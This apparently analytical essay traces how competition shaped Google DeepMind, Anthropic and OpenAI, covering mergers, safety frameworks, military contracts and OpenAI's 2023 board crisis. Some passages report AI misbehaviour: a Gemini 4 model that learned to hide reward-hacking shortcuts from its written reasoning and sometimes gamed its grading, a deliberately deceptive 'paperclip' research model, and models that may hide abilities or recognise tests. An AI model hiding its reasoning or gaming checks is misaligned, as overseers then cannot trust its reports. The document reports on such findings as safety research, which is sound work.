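Both leaders also said that the new unit would build AI safely and responsibly, but neither explained how a merger would help. It may have made this harder at first, because it put many of the people who built Google's models in a different unit from many of those who studied the models' harms. Brain had been part of Google Research, which kept the company's responsible-AI research when Brain left.

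In 2020 and 2021, Google fired several researchers who worked on AI ethics. Gizmodo's *Call Me 'DeepBrain'* (2023) reported that one of them, Margaret Mitchell, saw advantages in the merger because Brain had since struggled to hire and keep researchers.

The race models predict that this merger would put little extra pressure on other labs. The merger was more a result of competition than a cause of it, because competition from OpenAI gave Google a reason to combine two groups it had long kept apart.

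In April 2024 Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into DeepMind, saying that the first merger had "helped accelerate our Gemini models" (QR Code Press, *Sundar Pichai has announced that the AI model development teams will be*). In his memo, he also moved the responsible-AI researchers there to bring them closer to the people building the models, reversing the previous year's separation. The team behind the Gemini chatbot app joined that October, so DeepMind, which had once published research and left products to others, now ran one of the most widely used chatbots in the world.

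### The change of leadership in August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. He reports to Pichai, and his responsibilities include the Gemini models, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve software developers.

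In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a division of labour. Hassabis believed AGI was close and wanted time for "the big picture", including more work at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had already been spending a lot of time on outside engagements.

Dean left the same day to start Discovery Loop, a company that plans to automate scientific research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet's shares fell about 5 percent on the news of Hassabis's move.

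In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers disagreed with Google about what the change meant. They said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and that losing a chief executive without a replacement brought DeepMind further inside Google. One said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

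Google denied that power was shifting to California. A spokesperson said DeepMind remained committed to London, Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay there, and the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

The person who runs DeepMind day to day now works in Mountain View, which supports the engineers' account. But an office's location is weak evidence of who makes decisions, and the engineers spoke anonymously at a time of low morale. Nolan's sources did not describe a major research or release decision that leaders in Mountain View imposed despite opposition from colleagues in London, which would be better evidence.

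### The promise of faster progress

The merged lab needed about two and a half years to take the lead. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, outperformed its rivals and prompted OpenAI to declare a code red of its own, as Nolan recounts. In TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Mallaby gives some of the credit to how the merger was managed. He explains that Hassabis brought over a method from video game development, in which "strike teams" of researchers work towards a set result on shared code. Two rival groups with separate code would have found that difficult.

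The merger also let Google concentrate its chips on one family of models. If the two groups had equal shares of computing power and pooled them on one project, Gan's assumption about the returns to computing power implies that the project would move about 1.4 times as fast as either group had alone. That gain is useful but hardly enough to explain the whole recovery. Google was also buying far more chips at the same time, and nobody can observe how it would have done with them without the merger.

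Google's lead was narrow and did not last. By early 2026, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-5.2 at 50 on its Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 4.5 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Google retook the lead with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 57 against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and cost less than half as much to run, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

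In May 2026, Google promised to release its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and never released the model. By August, Google's strongest model was Gemini 3.6 Flash. Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that it ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

Engineers blamed the delay on a decision in the summer of 2025 to concentrate on protecting Google's search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals worked on coding and on agents that carry out long tasks. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in both areas. Company sources also told Axios that low morale had contributed to the delay, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu later gave a milder explanation,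 saying that Google "took a little bit of a step back" and chose to work on its smaller, faster Flash models (BolNews, *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap*, 2026).

The coding mistake suggests a drawback of the merger that neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned in 2023. A merged group can make decisions more simply and quickly, but a wrong decision then applies to everyone in it. Two groups with their own budgets might have chosen different priorities, and one might have chosen coding. This is speculation, since Brain and DeepMind could just as easily have made the same mistake separately.

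Google recovered quickly and is now close to the front again, though it does not lead. Between October 13 and November 18 it released four Gemini 4 models, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Carbon led the Intelligence Index from late October until Anthropic regained first place. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, so Google was at best third. Neon improved slightly on Carbon and cost about 17 percent less per task.

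Google had said before the August reorganisation that it was already training Gemini 4, and the first Gemini 4 model came out only ten weeks after the change, so the reorganisation probably deserves little of the credit. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that AI systems now help to design, tune and debug their successors. He called this a major factor in both the quality of the models and the pace of releases. New management may have helped Google to ship sooner, since Kavukcuoglu wanted to release an early version instead of waiting for a more polished one.

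The merger probably helped Google catch up the first time. It did not keep Google from falling behind again, and there is little evidence of how much it contributed to the second recovery.

For customers, the merger mainly meant that Google offered one strong family of models. Brain had built PaLM, which Google sold to developers until Gemini replaced it, and DeepMind had built language models such as Chinchilla but hadn't sold them. Customers lost a possible second supplier within Google and gained a stronger competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic.

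### What Google publishes

Sharing inside the company improved, if Mallaby is right about the common code, but outsiders came to learn less about its research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that publishing had become much harder. DeepMind said its updated policies still allowed its teams to publish and contribute to the wider field.

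The merger plausibly led Google's AI researchers to publish less freely, because it made them the suppliers of the company's main AI product. But OpenAI had already kept the size and design of GPT-4 secret in March 2023, a month before the merger. A separate DeepMind would have had the same reason to keep useful findings from competitors, and it might have done so too.

Google was also late with safety documents. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and test results, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to be open about its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

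The delay matters because a safety report is most useful before people rely on a model. Labeling a model "experimental" does little to reduce the danger if anyone can use it.

Google remained open about some of its work. In April 2025, the same month as the report on publishing limits, it released a 145-page plan for making very capable AI safe. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* criticises parts of the plan but praises Google for writing it down and sharing it. Google has less to lose by publishing safety research than by publishing better training methods, so a lab under commercial pressure can be expected to restrict research on training methods first.

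### Safety work inside the merged lab

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It sets thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels, for abilities that could lead to severe harm without precautions, for instance in cyberattacks or biology. When a model approaches a threshold, Google is meant to take measures such as tightening security around the model or limiting its use.

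Anthropic had published a similar policy eight months before Google, and OpenAI five months before. No law required Google to do the same, so the sequence fits the idea of a race to the top. But governments were also pressing labs for such policies, and Google signed a pledge to have one at the Seoul summit a few days after publishing its own. The merger may have made the framework easier to apply, because one unit now trained all of Google's most capable models.

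Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, who work on safety at DeepMind, wrote in August 2024 that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far that year. These figures do not support the fear, held by some observers at the time of the merger, that it would sideline DeepMind's safety researchers. However, the three did not give the growth of the whole lab, so the team's share of researchers may have risen or fallen.

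The team is part of a larger safety organisation within Google DeepMind that also trains the Gemini models to behave safely. This gives its researchers access to models during development, when problems are easier to fix. It also means that the executive responsible for shipping Gemini on time, now Kavukcuoglu, runs the organisation whose safety findings could delay it. The failed ethics board of 2014 was meant to provide a check from outside that chain of command.

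Google's disclosures about Gemini 4 were more timely than those about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13, 2026, the day it released the first Gemini 4 model. The paper reported an embarrassing mistake. In one training run, Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

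The model had partly learned to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, so a lab that makes this mistake without noticing could believe its model had become safer. Google cited the episode to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Sharing the finding is a good example of how a lab can reduce everyone's risk while giving up little, because other labs can use it without repeating the mistake.

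Google also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. Google ran these tests itself, so they cannot show what an independent evaluator with the same access would have found.

### The Pentagon agreement and the union bid

Google's 2014 promise to DeepMind's leaders about military use had lost most of its force long before the merger. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion. Google's cloud business came to sell DeepMind's technology to governments and their armed forces. One DeepMind employee told TIME in 2024, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more".

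In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. They also wanted a new body with the power to stop military customers from using DeepMind's technology. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Google said Nimbus was not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Three months after the letter, according to TIME's sources, Google had met none of the demands.

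In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles the commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026, it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, according to Fortune (2026), though Nolan later put the number at more than 580. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

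Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned in June and named the Pentagon deal as the trigger. Turner had argued against the deal inside the company for months and had tried to win Dean's support. Turner publicly gave the military's use of Google's AI as the reason for leaving, not the merger or a dispute over safety research.

A more independent DeepMind might have refused the military work, as its founders had once hoped it could. But independence from a large technology company does not guarantee refusal. OpenAI signed a similar agreement, as did xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Any lab that refused therefore risked serious consequences, although Google, with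 its enormous advertising business, could have withstood them more easily than most.

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind in London voted to unionise, aiming to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. Nolan calls this the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier lab and traces it to the anger over the 2025 change to the AI Principles.

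Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides disagreed about which employees the union would represent. Google said the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith. Some employees worried that managers in America would be less willing to compromise than those in London, which is one practical reason they care where decisions about DeepMind are made.

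## OpenAI's split and the founding of Anthropic

OpenAI began partly because its founders did not trust Google with powerful AI. In May 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if such AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Five years later, several of OpenAI's senior staff left to build AI their own way. They founded Anthropic, which is now OpenAI's closest competitor.

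### Who left and why

Dario Amodei, who oversaw research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020. Six colleagues joined him in founding Anthropic in 2021, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. One was his sister Daniela, who had run OpenAI's safety and policy teams. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Jack Clark had headed policy, and Chris Olah had studied what happens inside neural networks.

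The seven people who left were a small part of OpenAI's staff, but some of them knew how to plan and train a frontier model, a skill very few people had in 2020. Others followed, including Amanda Askell, who had written in 2019 about when competing labs can cooperate on safety.

Anthropic's founders told Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* that they wanted to build a safety-first company from the start. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) adds that they disagreed with OpenAI about its direction, including how it released and sold its models. OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. However, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the Microsoft deal was not why they left, and that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

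OpenAI's announcement in December 2020 described a friendlier parting. It said the group planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and Altman said he looked forward to working with them. The announcement did not mention a dispute over safety. When Vox asked about the split in 2023, OpenAI declined to comment.

The claim that safety caused the split comes mostly from the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and it helps them market the company. Their later conduct is better evidence of how much they meant it.

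### The race to the top

The theory behind Anthropic is the "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that it can take a precaution and still sell its models, putting pressure on rivals to do the same. Amodei defended this strategy in October 2026 in a long reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He argued that the pressure is much stronger when the lab setting the example is at the frontier. If a company with mediocre models published an excellent safety policy, its competitors would probably ignore it.

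Anthropic also argues that safety researchers need advanced models to study. In 2023, Vox watched safety researcher Evan Hubinger plan a version of Anthropic's model Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception, an experiment that requires a model capable of deceiving.

This theory is problematic because Anthropic can defend almost any commercial decision as a way of staying influential. A useful test is whether rivals have copied its precautions, particularly the expensive ones.

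### How safety frameworks spread

If other labs copied anything from Anthropic, it was most likely the safety framework. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

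Governments were pressing labs for safety policies in the same months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading labs make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | Britain publishes safety policies it requested from labs before its AI summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
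| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish frameworks or drafts around the deadline set in Seoul |
| September 2025 | California makes frameworks compulsory for large developers |

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* says that other leading companies "followed suit" after Anthropic. The order of events is consistent with this, and so is the content of the companies' policies, since OpenAI and Google also tie safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability.

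But the similarities may have a common source. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had helped develop the idea and was recommending it to labs generally. Britain's request also covered what it called "responsible capability scaling". An internal message from OpenAI or Google citing Anthropic's policy as a reason to write one would be much stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence than the dates are.

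Anthropic probably influenced the first two rivals, since it gave them a worked example of a safety policy and made not having one look bad. The Seoul pledge better explains the policies that labs published in February 2025. Lawmakers may be the more important imitators, because a law also binds labs that do not care about their reputation for safety. GovAI counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that build on these frameworks. However, California's law mostly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, so they still write many of their own rules.

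The rivals copied the policy's thresholds more faithfully than its commitment to stop work. Publishing thresholds is easy, but a lab that stops work while its competitors continue could lose its position. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it treated as needing its third level of protection. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth level before reaching the third, including detailed early-warning tests. Obsolete found that the current policy no longer contained this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that it did define capability thresholds for the fourth level, which was true, but the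 early-warning tests were missing.

### The cost of another competitor

The strongest objection to the founding of Anthropic is that it sped up the race it was meant to make safer. Some critics think adding a competitor did more harm than any safety work at Anthropic could offset.

Some direct evidence suggests that the split sped up the race between labs. Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022, partly to avoid setting off a race. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. ChatGPT then led Google to declare a code red and merge its two research groups. If the report is right, Anthropic helped start the race without releasing anything. However, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and was preparing to launch it, so the rivalry may have brought the race forward by months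 rather than years.

Anthropic has since become a much stronger competitor than OpenAI suggested when it announced the founders' research project. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, up 47 percent on the previous quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. That is an annual rate of about $68 billion. OpenAI reportedly told investors in October that its annual rate had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, though the two companies may count revenue differently. Customers gained a supplier that regularly has the best model on the market. That supplier would have lost its independence if Anthropic had accepted a merger that OpenAI's board proposed in November 2023.

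In Gan's model, going from two labs to three raises the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but Anthropic's founding is the kind of event the model describes, because the new lab reached the frontier and competes for the same customers.

It is hard to say what would have happened if Anthropic's founders had not left OpenAI. They might have helped OpenAI move faster, leaving fewer labs but a stronger leader. Lack of money probably would not have prevented Anthropic's founding. In a LessWrong discussion, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one early backer argued that venture capital would have funded Anthropic anyway, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. Someone replied that Anthropic would have had a harder start without investors who cared about safety, especially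 if the wider safety community had also refused to help. I find neither claim easy to check, but other people who left OpenAI have since raised money successfully, which favours the investor's view.

People inside the industry have made the same complaint. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Coxon thinks both companies care more about beating their rivals than about safety. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had lost its promise to pause seven months earlier when Anthropic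 removed it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outpaced its safety procedures. This promise applied regardless of what other labs did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains it.

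Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for narrowing its safety pledge. In a post quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, it argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

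The race models partly support this argument. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone removes only a fraction of the total danger and lowers its own chance of winning. If the lab that stops is the most careful one, a careless rival is more likely to win. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is against the lab's interests, since otherwise the lab would pause without one.

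The change also raises doubts about the race to the top. Anthropic had hoped its example would lead other labs to accept similar limits, and it withdrew the limit partly because they had not. It has since offered to slow down if its rivals do too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise with regular risk reports, outside review of some of them and a roadmap of planned safety work. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic had issued three more versions by late May.

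Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the policy itself as well as the February change. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots, such as errors and fraud.

Amodei defends the new version as necessary flexibility and says that Anthropic still makes sacrifices for safety. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release one to the general public until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. Its filters against biological weapons also block some legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise their looser rules to them.

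The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will still hold a model back without a written promise to do so. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind other labs, when a four-month delay could leave it with nothing competitive to sell.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic kept another costly commitment in the same week that it dropped one. It was already supplying the US military on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The department said it had no plans for either prohibited use, but that a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do. Amodei replied that current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

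Anthropic refused on February 26, the day before the Pentagon's deadline. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. The label threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Anthropic called the decision legally unsound and sued in March. The legal dispute was still going on in November, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

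Amodei cites the dispute as a strong example of Anthropic taking a stand that could have seriously damaged the company. The stand is hard to explain as marketing, because nobody at Anthropic could have known that sales would keep growing afterwards.

Anthropic's position mostly failed as an example to other labs. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours, and Google signed one in April. Altman said that OpenAI's contract respected the same two limits, although it allowed all lawful uses, so Anthropic's position arguably had some influence on the wording. But the rivals took the business, and other suppliers have good reason not to copy the most restrictive one if the government punishes it.

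### METR's reviews

The new policy relies on risk reports, so their quality matters. The first report, from February 2026, argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic published the next report in August, raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* presents this lapse as more serious than the new rating. Outsiders might never have learned of it without the report, which counts in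 favour of publishing one, but the lapse is also a reason to doubt Anthropic's other assurances.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment rating for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

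If the models were safe mostly because they were too weak to do enough damage, that becomes less reassuring as models improve. The review covered models up to July, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and METR says the company's feedback changed none of METR's conclusions. In the report, Anthropic acknowledges several of the weaknesses, including that models may hide abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes.

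Anthropic has also promised evaluators more access. It shared extensive private data with METR for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The November statement and the stock-market listing

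On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

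The organisers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, weakening its scaling policy in February, and lobbying to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment, but a month earlier Amodei had answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode.

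The first charge has solid support in Anthropic's own prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next, and that Claude accounted for more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Amodei called Anthropic's spending on faster AI research ordinary business for a frontier lab. That view is consistent with the race to the top, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks self-improving AI is too dangerous to build first.

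The lobbying charge is more disputed. The organisers say Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei says the company played a key part in passing California's SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. He has accepted that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

The statement's signatories judged Anthropic's conduct but did not test its models or compare its safety practices with other labs'. They write in the introduction that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, and they single Anthropic out for calling itself a safety company. A reader could accept every charge and still think Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI or Google. Some signatories also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

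The listing went ahead on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The shares, most of them newly issued, closed 17 percent higher. Anthropic sold another $26 billion privately to a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, and two of its direct competitors now own more of it than before. By a rough calculation, the company received about $105 billion before fees, over seven times what it had spent on infrastructure and computing power in the first nine months of the year.

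In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, outside money on this scale brings AGI closer. Whether it also raises the risk depends on the critical number of firms, which is unknown. Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said that AI would go very differently if people were "obsessed with safety" than if they paid it little attention, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The seven founders plan to give away 80 percent of their shares, and the company is putting 5 percent of its stock into a public-benefit fund. Some of that money could pay for safety research, possibly at groups that ought to be free to criticise Anthropic.

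New shareholders will have less power than they would at most companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. According to Exame, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still elect most of the board. The trust's members have a limited financial interest in the company's success, which should make it easier for them to back a delay that shareholders oppose. But they do not run the company day to day, and they could act on a danger only if they learned of it in time.

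## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 and its safety teams

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and within three days most of the staff were threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI three years earlier, briefly discussed taking it over. The board then gave in and Altman returned, so neither the takeover nor the move to Microsoft went ahead. Between 2024 and early 2026 OpenAI closed three of its safety teams. Critics took this as a sign that it cared less about safety, but OpenAI made its most expensive safety decisions after the last of those closures.

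### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to pursue safe and widely beneficial AI, not to serve investors. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors who did not work for the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from OpenAI that day.

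Sutskever explained his part under oath in October 2025, when lawyers questioned him for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had to wait until most directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

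In a section of the memo on safety review, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether OpenAI's top lawyer thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go to the safety board that checked models before release. Sutskever had not checked this with the lawyer. When he testified two years later, he still did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also said the dismissal was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

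OpenAI later hired a law firm to investigate, and published a summary saying that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of product safety or the pace of development. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that at the trial of Musk's case, Toner and McCauley also spoke of concerns about Altman's truthfulness. So the dispute was mostly about honesty, which still matters for safety because part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is building.

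### Two consolidations that nearly happened

The talks with Anthropic took place that weekend. Sutskever recalled a call on which Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then spoke to the Amodeis, who sounded excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive. The proposal was less strange than it sounds, because OpenAI was a nonprofit whose charter promised to assist a rival in some circumstances.

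Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI's board had, and that the directors had also asked Dario Amodei about replacing Altman. Sutskever was not a neutral witness, because he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he had little to gain from inventing the talks.

Around midnight on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever. The letter said that Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job, and Microsoft's technology chief publicly offered to match their pay.

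Hiring OpenAI's staff would have worked like a hire-and-license deal for almost a whole lab. Microsoft already had a broad licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models, so it mainly needed the people. It didn't need the board's consent to hire people who had resigned, whereas buying OpenAI would have required that consent and probably a merger review.

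If OpenAI's employees had moved to Microsoft en masse, the number of frontier labs would have stayed about the same, because Microsoft had no comparable model of its own, but an ordinary company would have controlled one of them instead of a nonprofit. A merger with Anthropic would have reduced the three leading labs to two on paper, but employees who were ready to quit over Altman's firing would probably not have stayed to work for the Amodeis. Anthropic might have acquired some models but few staff, while Microsoft gained a new lab.

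### Why the board gave in

On Sunday, after a day of talks about Altman's return, the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. It agreed to reinstate Altman late on Tuesday, the day after the staff's letter. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The board could have withstood pressure from investors, who also wanted Altman back, but it could not run a lab without researchers.

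Sutskever had badly misjudged how the staff would react, and testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He also described a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

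Toner's reply makes sense for a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company. But the directors no longer had the power to stop the work. If OpenAI had collapsed, largely the same people would have built much the same models at Microsoft, where the board would have had no say.

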